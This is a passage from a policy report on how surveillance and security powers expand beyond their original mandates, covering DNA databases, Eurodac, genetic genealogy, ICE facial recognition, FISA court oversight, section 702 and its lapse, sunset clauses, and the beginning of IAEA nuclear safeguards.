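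Two people from Sheffield challenged this. One, known as S, was 11 when the police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. The other, Michael Marper, was accused of harassing his partner, but prosecutors dropped the case. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that keeping their DNA and fingerprints violated their right to private life. The judges objected that the power was "blanket and indiscriminate" and took no account of a suspect's age or the seriousness of the offence. They pointed to Scotland, which kept the DNA of unconvicted adults only if they had been charged with violent or sexual offences, and only for a limited time.

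After the ruling, the Labour government proposed to keep most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years. Parliament passed the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which is closer to the Scottish model, only after a change of government. By the time the new rules took effect in October 2013, almost five years after the judgment, the authorities had deleted about 1.77 million DNA profiles and 1.67 million fingerprint records. They had also destroyed 7.75 million physical samples, which contain far more genetic information than the profiles.

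This seems to have done little damage to detection. About 61% of new crime-scene profiles matched somebody in the database in 2012–13, and about 63% did three years later. Some crimes must have gone unsolved because a profile was missing, but too few to lower the overall match rate.

Even after the reversal, police can keep an unconvicted person's DNA for renewable periods on national security grounds. Custody photographs have weaker protection. In 2012 the High Court ruled that London's police could not go on keeping photographs of unconvicted people under their existing policy. The government eventually responded by letting people apply for deletion, but few did, whereas the automatic deletion of DNA records had covered over a million people.

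### Eurodac, from asylum claims to policing

Eurodac began in 2003 as a fingerprint database for administering asylum claims. European Union rules make one country responsible for each claim, often the one where the applicant first arrived, and officials used the database to check whether an applicant had already been registered elsewhere. From 2015, the police and Europol, the EU's police agency, could also search the fingerprints when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, usually after trying other databases first. Peter Hustinx, then the EU's data protection supervisor, had objected in 2012 that the existence of the data was not enough reason to use it for another purpose.

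Eurodac's latest expansion took effect on 12 June 2026. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, says in *The new Eurodac is coming into force* (2026) that the system is being transformed into a broader tool for migration and asylum policy. Eurodac now stores facial images and identity documents as well as fingerprints, and it connects to the EU's other border databases. Officials register children from age 6 instead of 14, which the EU defends partly as a way to trace missing and trafficked children. For people who cross a border irregularly, officials keep the data for five years, up from 18 months.

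The long title of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) lists asylum, the identification of people staying illegally, and law enforcement among its purposes. The European Parliament voted for the change openly, so in this report's terms it was an open extension rather than mission creep. But the people in the Eurodac database cannot vote in European Parliament elections, and those who gave fingerprints to claim asylum could hardly refuse.

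### How a cousin's upload identifies a stranger

Genetic genealogy can identify people whose DNA no government has ever held. CODIS profiles cover 20 places in the genome, which is sometimes enough to reveal a close relative but too few to recognise a distant cousin. Genealogy websites can find distant cousins because they compare hundreds of thousands of places.

Suppose a woman uploads her DNA results to such a site to look for lost relatives. The police upload DNA from a murder scene, and the site reports that the unknown man shares a little under 1% of his DNA with her. They are probably third cousins, with a pair of great-great-grandparents in common. A genealogist uses birth records, obituaries and social media to trace that couple's descendants, then narrows the list by sex, age and where they lived. Detectives follow the most likely man until he throws away a cup, then compare the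 DNA on it with the crime scene sample. He never uploaded his DNA, and the woman may not know he exists. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a database covering about 2% of a population could provide a match at least this close for nearly everyone in that population.

In April 2018, California police used this method to arrest Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer, who later admitted 13 murders. They had searched GEDmatch, a small site run by hobbyists, without asking its owners. The owners then changed the terms to allow police searches only for murder and sexual assault. Within months they broke that promise to their users by making an exception for police in Utah, who were looking for someone who had choked a 71-year-old woman while she practised the organ in a church. The search led to a 17-year-old.

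In May 2019, after complaints, GEDmatch excluded users from police searches unless they opted in. It also expanded the list of eligible crimes to include robbery and aggravated assault. By November, about 185,000 of its 1.3 million users had opted in. But a Florida judge had already given a detective a warrant to search the profiles of all users, and GEDmatch complied. In July 2020, hackers changed the settings, making all profiles visible to police for about three hours. The Intercept reported in 2023 that some genealogists working with police had used a loophole to see users who had opted out. The opt-in rule reduced the number of profiles available for ordinary searches, but GEDmatch still kept the excluded profiles on its server.

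Genetic genealogy has also brought substantial benefits. The legal scholar Tracey Dowdeswell counted more than 600 cases that it had helped to solve by the end of 2023, many of them decades old. But within a year GEDmatch expanded the list of crimes for which police could search its database, which suggests that it would be hard to limit the technique to murders and rapes, where it is most valuable.

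### Border photographs on city streets

In 2025, US immigration agents began to use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from their faces. An agent points the phone at someone and sees a name, date of birth and nationality, and whether a judge has ordered the person's deportation. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* cites user manuals that say the app searches images from DHS, the State Department and state police. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that the underlying databases held more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents had used the app on American protesters as well as suspected immigrants.

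Many of the images came from travellers. Customs officers photograph people at airports and land borders to check that they match their passports, and Biometric Update's *ICE's facial recognition app raises alarms over expansion of domestic surveillance* reports that agents now use those pictures far from any border. The article quotes a critic who says Congress never authorised this. DHS also keeps each new photograph taken with the app for 15 years, even if the person turns out to be a citizen, according to an internal document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

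In November 2025, border officials released a similar app for state and local police, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. So the images gained a new purpose, new targets and new users in one year. Such an app could prevent some wrongful detentions by quickly confirming people's citizenship, but it could also cause them through false matches.

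### Why deletion matters more than a promise

The government needed only an app to search photographs it already had, whereas photographing 200 million people to recognise them on the street would have taken years and met fierce resistance. This is another example of Volokh's cost-lowering slope, but stored data also keep new uses easy for every later government, including ones nobody had in mind when the collection began. The people affected seldom have a say. A traveller has no practical way to refuse a passport check, and a third cousin doesn't know that a relative has uploaded DNA data.

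A ban on new uses leaves the data in place, and a later legislature, minister or judge can lift it. Deletion is the only measure in these cases that fully removed the option of a new search. If the British police now wanted the DNA of the people whose records they deleted, they would have to find and swab each one. Deletion can't undo an arrest that followed from a match or remove copies that another agency has made, and it means giving up some future leads.

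The DNA-synthesis enforcer would need to store past orders for some time, because a careful attacker could split a dangerous sequence into twenty harmless-looking orders placed over several months. It would not obviously need to store them for thirty years. If a drugs agency won access in 2040, it could search back only to 2038 if the enforcer deleted orders after two years, but could search every order since the system began if the enforcer kept everything.

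## Can oversight bodies hold secret agencies to their mandate?

Oversight bodies have repeatedly caught American intelligence agencies exceeding their mandates, but usually after the violations had gone on for years. They have been better at making agencies change a particular practice than at stopping a programme from growing.

### COINTELPRO

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church made the first thorough investigation of the country's intelligence agencies. Its clearest example of a spreading mandate was COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt political groups, which the FBI began in 1956 against the Communist Party, which received money from Moscow. Agents spread false rumours and sent anonymous letters meant to break up marriages or get people sacked. The FBI then used the same methods against the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups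 in 1964, black organisations in 1967 and the student left in 1968. The committee counted 2,370 approved actions.

The FBI's job was to counter subversion, and it reasoned that Communists might infiltrate any organisation. Agents therefore watched non-communist groups to find out whether Communists had joined them. Like the later case for collecting everyone's phone records, this reasoning could justify watching anyone. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years, although a report from the first year had found that the NAACP tended to avoid Communists.

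The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, citing an adviser's alleged communist ties. In 1964 it sent him a recording and an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence division, told the Church Committee that agents "did not differentiate" and used the same methods on domestic targets as on Soviet spies.

COINTELPRO became public only after a burglary. In March 1971 activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers. The next month J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the programme, which had run for almost fifteen years.

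### A court that almost never refuses

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House of Representatives followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 then required a judge's approval for most foreign intelligence wiretaps in the United States. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That finding cannot rest only on an American's lawful speech or political activity, a rule that would have excluded many of COINTELPRO's targets. The chief justice chooses eleven federal judges for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews these applications. The court usually hears only from the government.

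The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court prompts changes to far more applications than it rejects. By the end of 2012 it had received almost 34,000 applications and rejected about a dozen, which led critics to call it a rubber stamp, but those figures cover only final applications. The court's staff lawyers read a draft first and tell the Justice Department what is likely to trouble the judge, and the department often changes or withdraws it. The presiding judge, Reggie Walton, had the court track these changes for three months in 2013, and about 24% of applications changed substantially. According to fuller figures the federal courts have since published, in 2017 the judges granted 1,147 of 1,614 applications as proposed, modified 391, and refused 50 in part and 26 outright.

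The court's handling of drug surveillance shows how little can be learned from counting its refusals. In 2024 Congress extended section 702, the power to collect foreigners' messages from American companies, to cover drug trafficking. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the American spy agencies, the court in February 2025 rejected the government's first application to use the new power. The court wanted the NSA and CIA to apply a stricter test before keeping or searching for information about Americans. The agencies rewrote their rules, and the court approved them 48 days later. The statistics record one refusal and one approval, but the government got its drug programme, with somewhat better protection for Americans.

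### What the judges couldn't see

A judge can test the reasoning in an application much more easily than the facts. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published a review of four successive applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. A different judge had approved each one. Horowitz found 17 significant errors and omissions. The FBI had not told the court, for example, that Page had given the CIA information about his earlier contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email to say that Page was not a CIA source. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open its investigation. The Justice Department conceded that at least two of the four orders were invalid.

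To see whether the Page case was exceptional, Horowitz's office examined 29 other applications. FBI agents must keep a file of evidence supporting every factual claim they make to the court, and the office found more than 400 failures to follow that procedure. Most were minor, and the Justice Department considered only two of the errors it identified to be material. So the Page applications were probably much worse than usual. But the judges saw the claims without the supporting files, so they could hardly have told a careful application from a careless one.

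The court's most important findings have concerned whole programmes.

| Ruling | What the agency had done | How long it had gone on | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The NSA checked incoming phone records against 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required test of suspicion | More than two and a half years | For about six months the NSA generally needed the court's approval for each search |
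| 2011 | The NSA collected tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year from internet cables | About three years | The NSA adopted stricter rules and deleted older data |
| 2017 | NSA analysts searched the cable data for Americans, which the 2011 rules forbade | Up to five years | The NSA stopped collecting messages that only mentioned a target |
| 2018 | FBI agents searched section 702 data for Americans without proper grounds | At least a year | The FBI had to record its reasons before agents read what such a search found |
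| 2025 | An FBI tool let agents search for Americans without the required records | At least several months | The Justice Department reported that it had shut the tool down |

In most of these cases the court learned of the problem because the government reported it, often after internal reviewers had found it. The court has no investigators of its own, and Walton said in 2013 that it was "forced to rely upon the accuracy" of what the government provides. Sometimes the government had given it inaccurate information for years. In the 2011 ruling, Judge John Bates complained that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme for the third time in less than three years.

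The court can end the government's authority to use section 702 if the violations are serious enough, but it has never done so. It has usually given the agencies time to correct their procedures and then approved the new ones.

### Counting the FBI's searches for Americans

Judge James Boasberg's 2018 ruling concerned searches of messages the government had already collected. The Intercept (2019) reported that the FBI ran about 3.1 million searches related to Americans in 2017, compared with 7,500 by the CIA and NSA together. In the ruling, however, the 3.1 million covered all searches on one FBI system, and Boasberg inferred that a significant share were for Americans.

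The violations continued after 2018. Between 2020 and early 2022, the FBI made more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Their targets included Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the attack on the Capitol, and journalists. An analyst also searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that a foreign government was trying to influence the campaign. Government reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify the search. Reading someone's messages is much milder than trying to wreck their marriage, but the FBI was again using a security power on people engaged in lawful politics.

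Part of the cause was the FBI's software, which until 2021 included section 702 data in searches by default, so an agent looking up a name for an ordinary case could search that data without meaning to. The FBI then made agents choose to include the data, required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and, later, required a written reason. The 2024 Act put such rules into law. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. It banned most searches made only to find evidence of ordinary crimes.

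The number of searches fell enormously, as ODNI's reports show:

| Year ending in November | Search terms for Americans used by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures use a method the FBI adopted for its 2022 count, which counts each search term, such as an email address, only once, however many agents search for it. The older method counted every search and gave a total of about 3.4 million for 2021, so the new method explains very little of the fall. A single investigation of foreign cyberattacks distorts the figures more, because it produced about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches. Without it, the number would still have fallen by almost 90% the following year. The count also includes some foreigners, because if one person in a batch of fifty is American, the FBI counts all fifty.

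More than half of the search terms used in 2025 concerned people who were already targets or subjects of an FBI investigation. The official fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 98.9% of the reviewed searches followed the rules.

The count is incomplete, so it doesn't show that oversight was an impressive success. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) recounts that Justice Department reviewers learned in August 2024 of an FBI tool for filtering section 702 messages. Suppose an FBI agent opens the messages of an arms dealer in Dubai and filters them to show only those exchanged with a man in Baltimore. The agent sees much the same messages as if he had typed in the Baltimore man's name. But the FBI did not treat this filtering as a search, so it recorded no reason, obtained no approval and left it out of the statistics. Nobody knows how many such searches agents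 made in 2024.

In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) accepted that court opinions and an inspector general's report suggested the FBI had committed fewer violations since the 2024 Act. But she pointed out that neither could cover searches the FBI had not tracked. Filtering is very unlikely to have replaced the hundreds of thousands of searches that disappeared before 2024, since much of that fall came from changing the software's default. The smaller changes in the number of searches since then are much less reliable.

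### The ruling of 17 March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed its approval of section 702 for another year, in an opinion that was still secret in late November. The American Prospect (2026) recounts a New York Times report of 9 April that the judge had also objected to tools agencies use to process messages. According to the Brennan Center, press reports suggest that the FBI had been using another filter much like the one it had shut down, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. If so, the official counts for 2025 are incomplete too.

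Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, has read the opinion. In a letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He could not give details in public, so he put them in a classified letter for senators to read in a secure room. His account may be accurate, but he has long wanted to restrict section 702. Outsiders can't check his account or read the government's explanation of the tools.

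The leaders of the intelligence committee, one from each party, asked for the opinion's release by 15 May, while Congress was debating whether to renew the law. The administration didn't release it. The 2024 Act gave the administration 180 days to complete a declassification review, and Starks (2026), in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, reports that senators and civil liberties groups put the deadline at 13 September. Section 702 has since lapsed, but the March ruling allows collection to continue until March 2027. On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for the opinion. It was then 72 days overdue, according to Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*.

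### Dismissing the overseers

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examined the phone records programme and section 702 in 2014, has five seats, filled from both parties for six-year terms. It can read classified material and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, the White House asked the board's Democratic members to resign within two days. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) describes how Trump dismissed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten after they refused. The chair also left, and only one member, a Republican, remained. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue work it had already approved. In September 2025 the board still published a review of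 privacy safeguards, which found that the agencies had updated their procedures as required.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and their case went to Reggie Walton, the judge who had restricted the NSA's phone searches in 2009. The law does not expressly stop a president from firing board members, but in May 2025 Walton ruled that firing them at will was incompatible with an independent, expert body. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) sets out the reasoning. An appeals court suspended his order in July and later paused the case to await a Supreme Court ruling about the Federal Trade Commission.

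That ruling came on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress may not protect the commission's members from dismissal without cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). LeBlanc can still argue that the privacy board is different because it only investigates and advises, whereas the commission enforces the law against companies, but his position is now much weaker. The appeal seems to have been still undecided on 13 November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to protect the board. Felten's time in office would have ended by January 2026, so he can no longer get his seat back even if he wins.

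### Restraint or respectability?

Some critics think oversight mainly makes surveillance respectable. The secret court's approval in 2006 gave the NSA's phone programme a firmer legal basis than the president's authorisation alone, and the programme ran for another nine years. The court also renewed section 702 in the same ruling that objected to the agencies' search tools. The number of foreigners targeted under section 702 grew by another 30% between 2023 and 2025, to 349,823.

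But overseers did detect abuses and get some of them stopped. The NSA stopped collecting messages that mentioned a target but were not to or from one, and the FBI's recorded searches for Americans have fallen sharply. Nothing the court has made public resembles COINTELPRO's campaigns of sabotage. The violations in the table took three to five years to come to light, which is a long time but shorter than COINTELPRO took.

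Both views fit the evidence because they concern different things. Overseers enforce a mandate as it stands. Section 702 permits surveillance of foreigners on a huge scale, so growth in the number of foreign targets breaks no rule. When Congress added drug trafficking, the court had to ensure that the agencies pursued traffickers properly. Such a court can limit creep that happens through agency practice, but it can do little to stop an openly approved extension. It is also impossible to know how much the overseers missed, because a year with few reported violations may mean that an agency behaved well or that nobody looked in the right place.

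Still, the cases suggest which features help an overseer:

- Access to raw records. Horowitz found the errors in the Page applications because his staff could read the FBI's files. Logs of searches were similarly useful to the Justice Department's reviewers, but they contained only what the FBI counted as a search. The DNA-synthesis enforcer could log everything it did automatically, and someone would still have to decide which entries the overseers should treat as searches.
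- An opposing advocate. The surveillance court approved the phone programme after hearing only the government, whereas the New York court that ruled against it also heard from opponents. In 2015 Congress told the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers in important cases unless it saw good reason not to, and in 2018 Boasberg accepted part of their argument against the FBI's procedures. Defendants can also bring challenges, but slowly. In the case discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), a judge ruled in December 2024 that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching for a man it had arrested in 2011.
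- Publication. In March 2013 Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false but could not lawfully say why, and the public found out only from Edward Snowden's leak three months later.
- Secure tenure. Trump could dismiss the privacy board's members by email, but he cannot dismiss the surveillance court's judges, who hold lifetime appointments as federal judges. That protection let a judge object to the agencies' tools in March 2026 without risking his or her job. It did not get the objection published.

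## Do expiry dates work?

Expiry dates have ended a few security powers and forced changes to others, but legislatures have more often renewed expiring powers or made them permanent. An expiry date ends a power on a set day unless legislators vote to keep it, so, unlike an oversight body, it doesn't depend on anyone finding a violation.

An expiry date means that the people who want to keep a power have to act, rather than the people who want to end it. Repealing a permanent American law over the president's veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If the law has an expiry date, 41 senators can end it by blocking a renewal, since the Senate normally needs 60 votes to close a debate. The yearly expiry of national emergencies doesn't have this effect, because the president can renew them alone.

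Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that a temporary law is easier to pass and harder to maintain than a permanent one. Legislators who would refuse a permanent power may accept one that lasts four years, but its supporters then have to find a majority again. By that time everyone should know more about the threat and about how the power works. A sunset clause is therefore a bad trade if the later vote is a formality, because it can let through a power that would otherwise have failed.

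In November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, initially for six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law, the Terrorism Act 2000, replaced it. The government used the 2000 Act to ban Palestine Action.

Canada, by contrast, let two counterterrorism powers lapse for a while. After September 11 its parliament gave judges the power to compel people to testify about terrorism, and police the power to briefly detain suspects to prevent an attack. Both powers were set to expire after five years. The police hardly used either, and in 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them. It voted to bring them back in 2013, days after the Boston Marathon bombing. John Ip, a legal scholar in New Zealand, found a similarly mixed record for expiry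 dates in *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013).

### The Patriot Act's deadlines

The Patriot Act of 2001 set an expiry date of 31 December 2005 for 16 of its surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave new expiry dates to the other two, including section 215, which covered business records. Congress then renewed section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011, while the NSA was secretly using it to collect phone records in bulk.

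The next deadline, 1 June 2015, came after Edward Snowden's leak and a court ruling against the phone programme. Senate leaders wanted to renew section 215 unchanged but could not get the votes. The section lapsed briefly, and Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. The deadline helped opponents of the programme because its defenders risked losing the whole section if they refused to compromise. Earlier deadlines had not helped opponents because the programme was still secret.

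Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020, although both houses had majorities for renewing it. The House of Representatives passed a renewal bill by 278 votes to 136. In May the Senate voted 80 to 16 for a version with stronger safeguards. President Trump, still angry about the FBI's wiretap of his former adviser Carter Page, then threatened a veto. Republican support collapsed and House leaders cancelled their vote. The FBI had wiretapped Page under a different part of the law, so section 215 lapsed largely because of a dispute over another surveillance power.

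Even then, the law let the FBI keep using the power in any investigation that had begun before the deadline, and an investigation of al-Qaeda or a foreign spy service can run for decades. For new investigations, the FBI went back to a 1998 version of the power, which covers only the records of transport companies, hotels, storage firms and car-hire firms.

### How section 702 lapsed

Section 702, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The main dispute was over searching those messages for information about Americans. Reformers wanted the FBI to show a judge probable cause and get a warrant first. Officials replied that a warrant was legally unnecessary and too cumbersome (Newsday, 2026), and that they had already reduced improper searches.

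Judges also disagree about whether these searches need a warrant. According to Brookings, the surveillance court has rejected the argument that the Constitution requires one, while an appeals court opinion in 2019 and a New York judge's ruling in 2024 supported it. In April 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant failed on a 212 to 212 tie.

In April 2026, 20 House Republicans joined nearly all Democrats to block an unchanged 18-month renewal, as Roll Call reports. Congress then extended the deadline by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* lists its concessions, which included approval by a lawyer and criminal penalties for improper searches, but no warrant requirement. The bill also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, a condition the Senate's Republican leader had already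 ruled out. The next day Congress extended the deadline again, to 12 June.

By early June the two parties were close to another three-year deal. Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, the official who oversees the spy agencies. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency, had no known experience in national security, and had used his post to promote mortgage fraud investigations of Trump's perceived enemies. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a strong supporter of section 702, compared the appointment to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old boy", according to The Washington Times (2026).

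Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* reports that a Senate motion to advance an extension failed 47 to 52 on 5 June, with seven Republicans opposed. On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension 198 to 218, and Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June. It had lapsed only once before since Congress created it in 2008, for a brief period in 2024 when the Senate narrowly missed a midnight deadline.

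Democratic leaders on the intelligence committees had been ready to renew much the same powers a few days earlier, before the change in who would control them. A permanent law would have given those leaders little leverage over who controlled the powers, so the expiry date did provide a check, though not the considered review of the threat that expiry dates are meant to prompt.

### Nine more months of collection

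Collection continued after the 2008 law lapsed because the law has a transition clause. Under that clause, any order, authorisation or directive "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that document, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court's approval of 17 March 2026 therefore remains valid until March 2027, about nine months after the lapse, and the court keeps its power to supervise the agencies.

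The law seems to require companies to keep cooperating, although some supporters of section 702 warned that they would stop. Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said providers had told Congress in 2024 that the court's approval would not be enough for them. But the transition clause preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits, and a company that refuses a valid directive risks fines of at least $250,000 a day, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). In 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired, the court held that it could still enforce directives issued under that law.

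The companies kept cooperating, which made Congress less anxious to act. One House Republican complained in the Washington Examiner's *Cellphone companies still collecting surveillance data on foreign threats despite FISA lapse* that this made the law "very difficult long-term to reauthorize". The clause keeps the country from losing intelligence because of a missed deadline. It also somewhat weakens warnings like Himes's, quoted by IAPP, a privacy association, that people would blame a lapse for any "bomb in Grand Central". But it lets the executive and the court extend a power for up to a year past the date Congress chose.

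Once the court's approval runs out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, and it had almost 350,000 targets in 2025. The Republican chairs of two Senate committees have asked the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. This way around an expiry date has a precedent, because the NSA first collected phone records on the president's authority alone.

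The Senate later confirmed Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor whom both parties found more acceptable than Pulte, as permanent director, but that did not settle the matter either. The Washington Examiner's *Jay Clayton confirmed as Trump's new director of national intelligence* reports that Trump now wanted any renewal paired with a bill requiring voters to show identification.

In November the Democrats won both houses, and some supporters of section 702 tried to renew it before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that a Republican senator proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Himes also wanted to act quickly, because he expected "a very different 702" in early 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden opposed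 a quick renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to achieving them. Congress had still not renewed the law in late November.

Congress had previously attached a temporary extension of section 702 to the defence bill. Doing so weakens the expiry date, because legislators who object to the surveillance can then vote against it only by also voting against the military's budget plans. The 2026 defence bill was a less reliable way than usual to pass an extension. It passed the House by only 216 to 212 in July, and Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

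### The Coronavirus Act

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 mostly ended on time. Parliament passed it in under a week in March 2020, with a two-year limit on most of its powers and a House of Commons vote every six months. MPs voted to keep it by 330 to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal count that October. Ministers dropped some powers early, and most of the others expired in March 2022.

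The six-monthly votes did little to correct mistakes, because members could only keep or reject the temporary provisions as a whole. One provision let the police detain people who might be infectious. Prosecutors reviewed the charges police had brought under it and found every one was wrong, yet members kept the power in the first two votes. Rejecting it would also have meant losing measures that helped courts and hospitals cope.

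The expiry date also did not cover the most intrusive measures. Ministers imposed England's lockdowns under a 1984 public health law that has no expiry date. The lockdown rules had their own time limits, but a minister could use the same law to make new rules.

### Should each renewal be harder than the last?

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter kind of expiry date in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a major terrorist attack, the president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for two months. A second two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, a third 70%, and any later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority of the National Assembly and any later one needs 60%.

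Ackerman wanted to stop a frightened or loyal majority from making an emergency permanent. A danger that is still obvious should win votes from the opposition as well as from the president's allies.

Applying his percentages to the section 702 votes gives a rough idea of their effect, although he designed them for short emergencies, not for surveillance laws that last for years.

| Vote | Share needed | House | Senate | Result under rising majorities |
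|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (original law) | 50% | 293–129 (69%) | 69–28 (71%) | Passes |
| 2012 | 60% | 301–118 (72%) | 73–23 (76%) | Passes |
| 2018 | 70% | 256–164 (61%) | 65–34 (66%) | Fails |
| 2024 | 80% | 273–147 (65%) | 60–34 (64%) | Fails |
| April 2026 (three years) | 80% | 235–191 (55%) | No vote | Fails |

Section 702 would have ended in January 2018, before the FBI made hundreds of thousands of improper searches between 2020 and 2022, and before Congress extended it to drug trafficking and the vetting of travellers. It would also have ended before the 2022 drone strike that killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, and the discovery in 2024 of a plot against a Taylor Swift concert in Austria, both of which supporters credit partly to section 702. If the count had started with the first renewal instead of the original law, the 2018 bill would have needed 60%. It would have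 cleared that threshold in the House by four votes, and section 702 would have lasted until 2024.

Legislators cast these votes under ordinary rules and would have behaved differently under Ackerman's. In 2018 the supporters of section 702 could renew it without the reformers. If they had needed 70% of the vote, they would probably have had to offer a warrant requirement. A requirement for rising majorities might therefore have narrowed the power rather than ended it.

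An expiry date can end a defence while the danger remains. If renewal needed 80% of the vote, 88 of the 435 representatives could block it against the wishes of everyone else, even if they agreed that the danger was real. In 2026 politicians tied the renewal of section 702 to demands about an appointment, a digital currency and voter identification. The smaller the minority that can block a renewal, the more of these demands the renewal's supporters would have to meet.

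This is a serious problem for the DNA-synthesis enforcer. A wave of terrorist attacks may pass, but people won't forget how to make a pathogen, and a patient attacker could wait for the treaty to expire. At the 1 in 1,000 yearly risk assumed earlier, a year's gap would lead to eight million deaths on average if the enforcer would otherwise have prevented the catastrophe. Rising majorities would make more sense for any extra tasks the treaty states gave the enforcer, each with its own expiry date and vote. If a fifth of the states then blocked the renewal of drug searches, the search for pathogens would continue.

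## Has nuclear inspection stayed narrow, and why?

Nuclear inspection has stayed mostly narrow without an expiry date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, check that they comply. The agency's inspectors now visit more places and use more kinds of information than they did at first, but they still look for nuclear material that somebody might turn into a bomb.

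### Counting uranium and plutonium

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the model for most of its agreements, gives the agency's checks, called safeguards, the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that a state does not divert nuclear material to nuclear explosives. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, explains that diversion means using the material for a purpose the agreement prohibits. Running a tank factory on nuclear electricity is therefore not diversion.

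The agreement aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount from which the agency thinks someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. An IAEA table lists it as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium.

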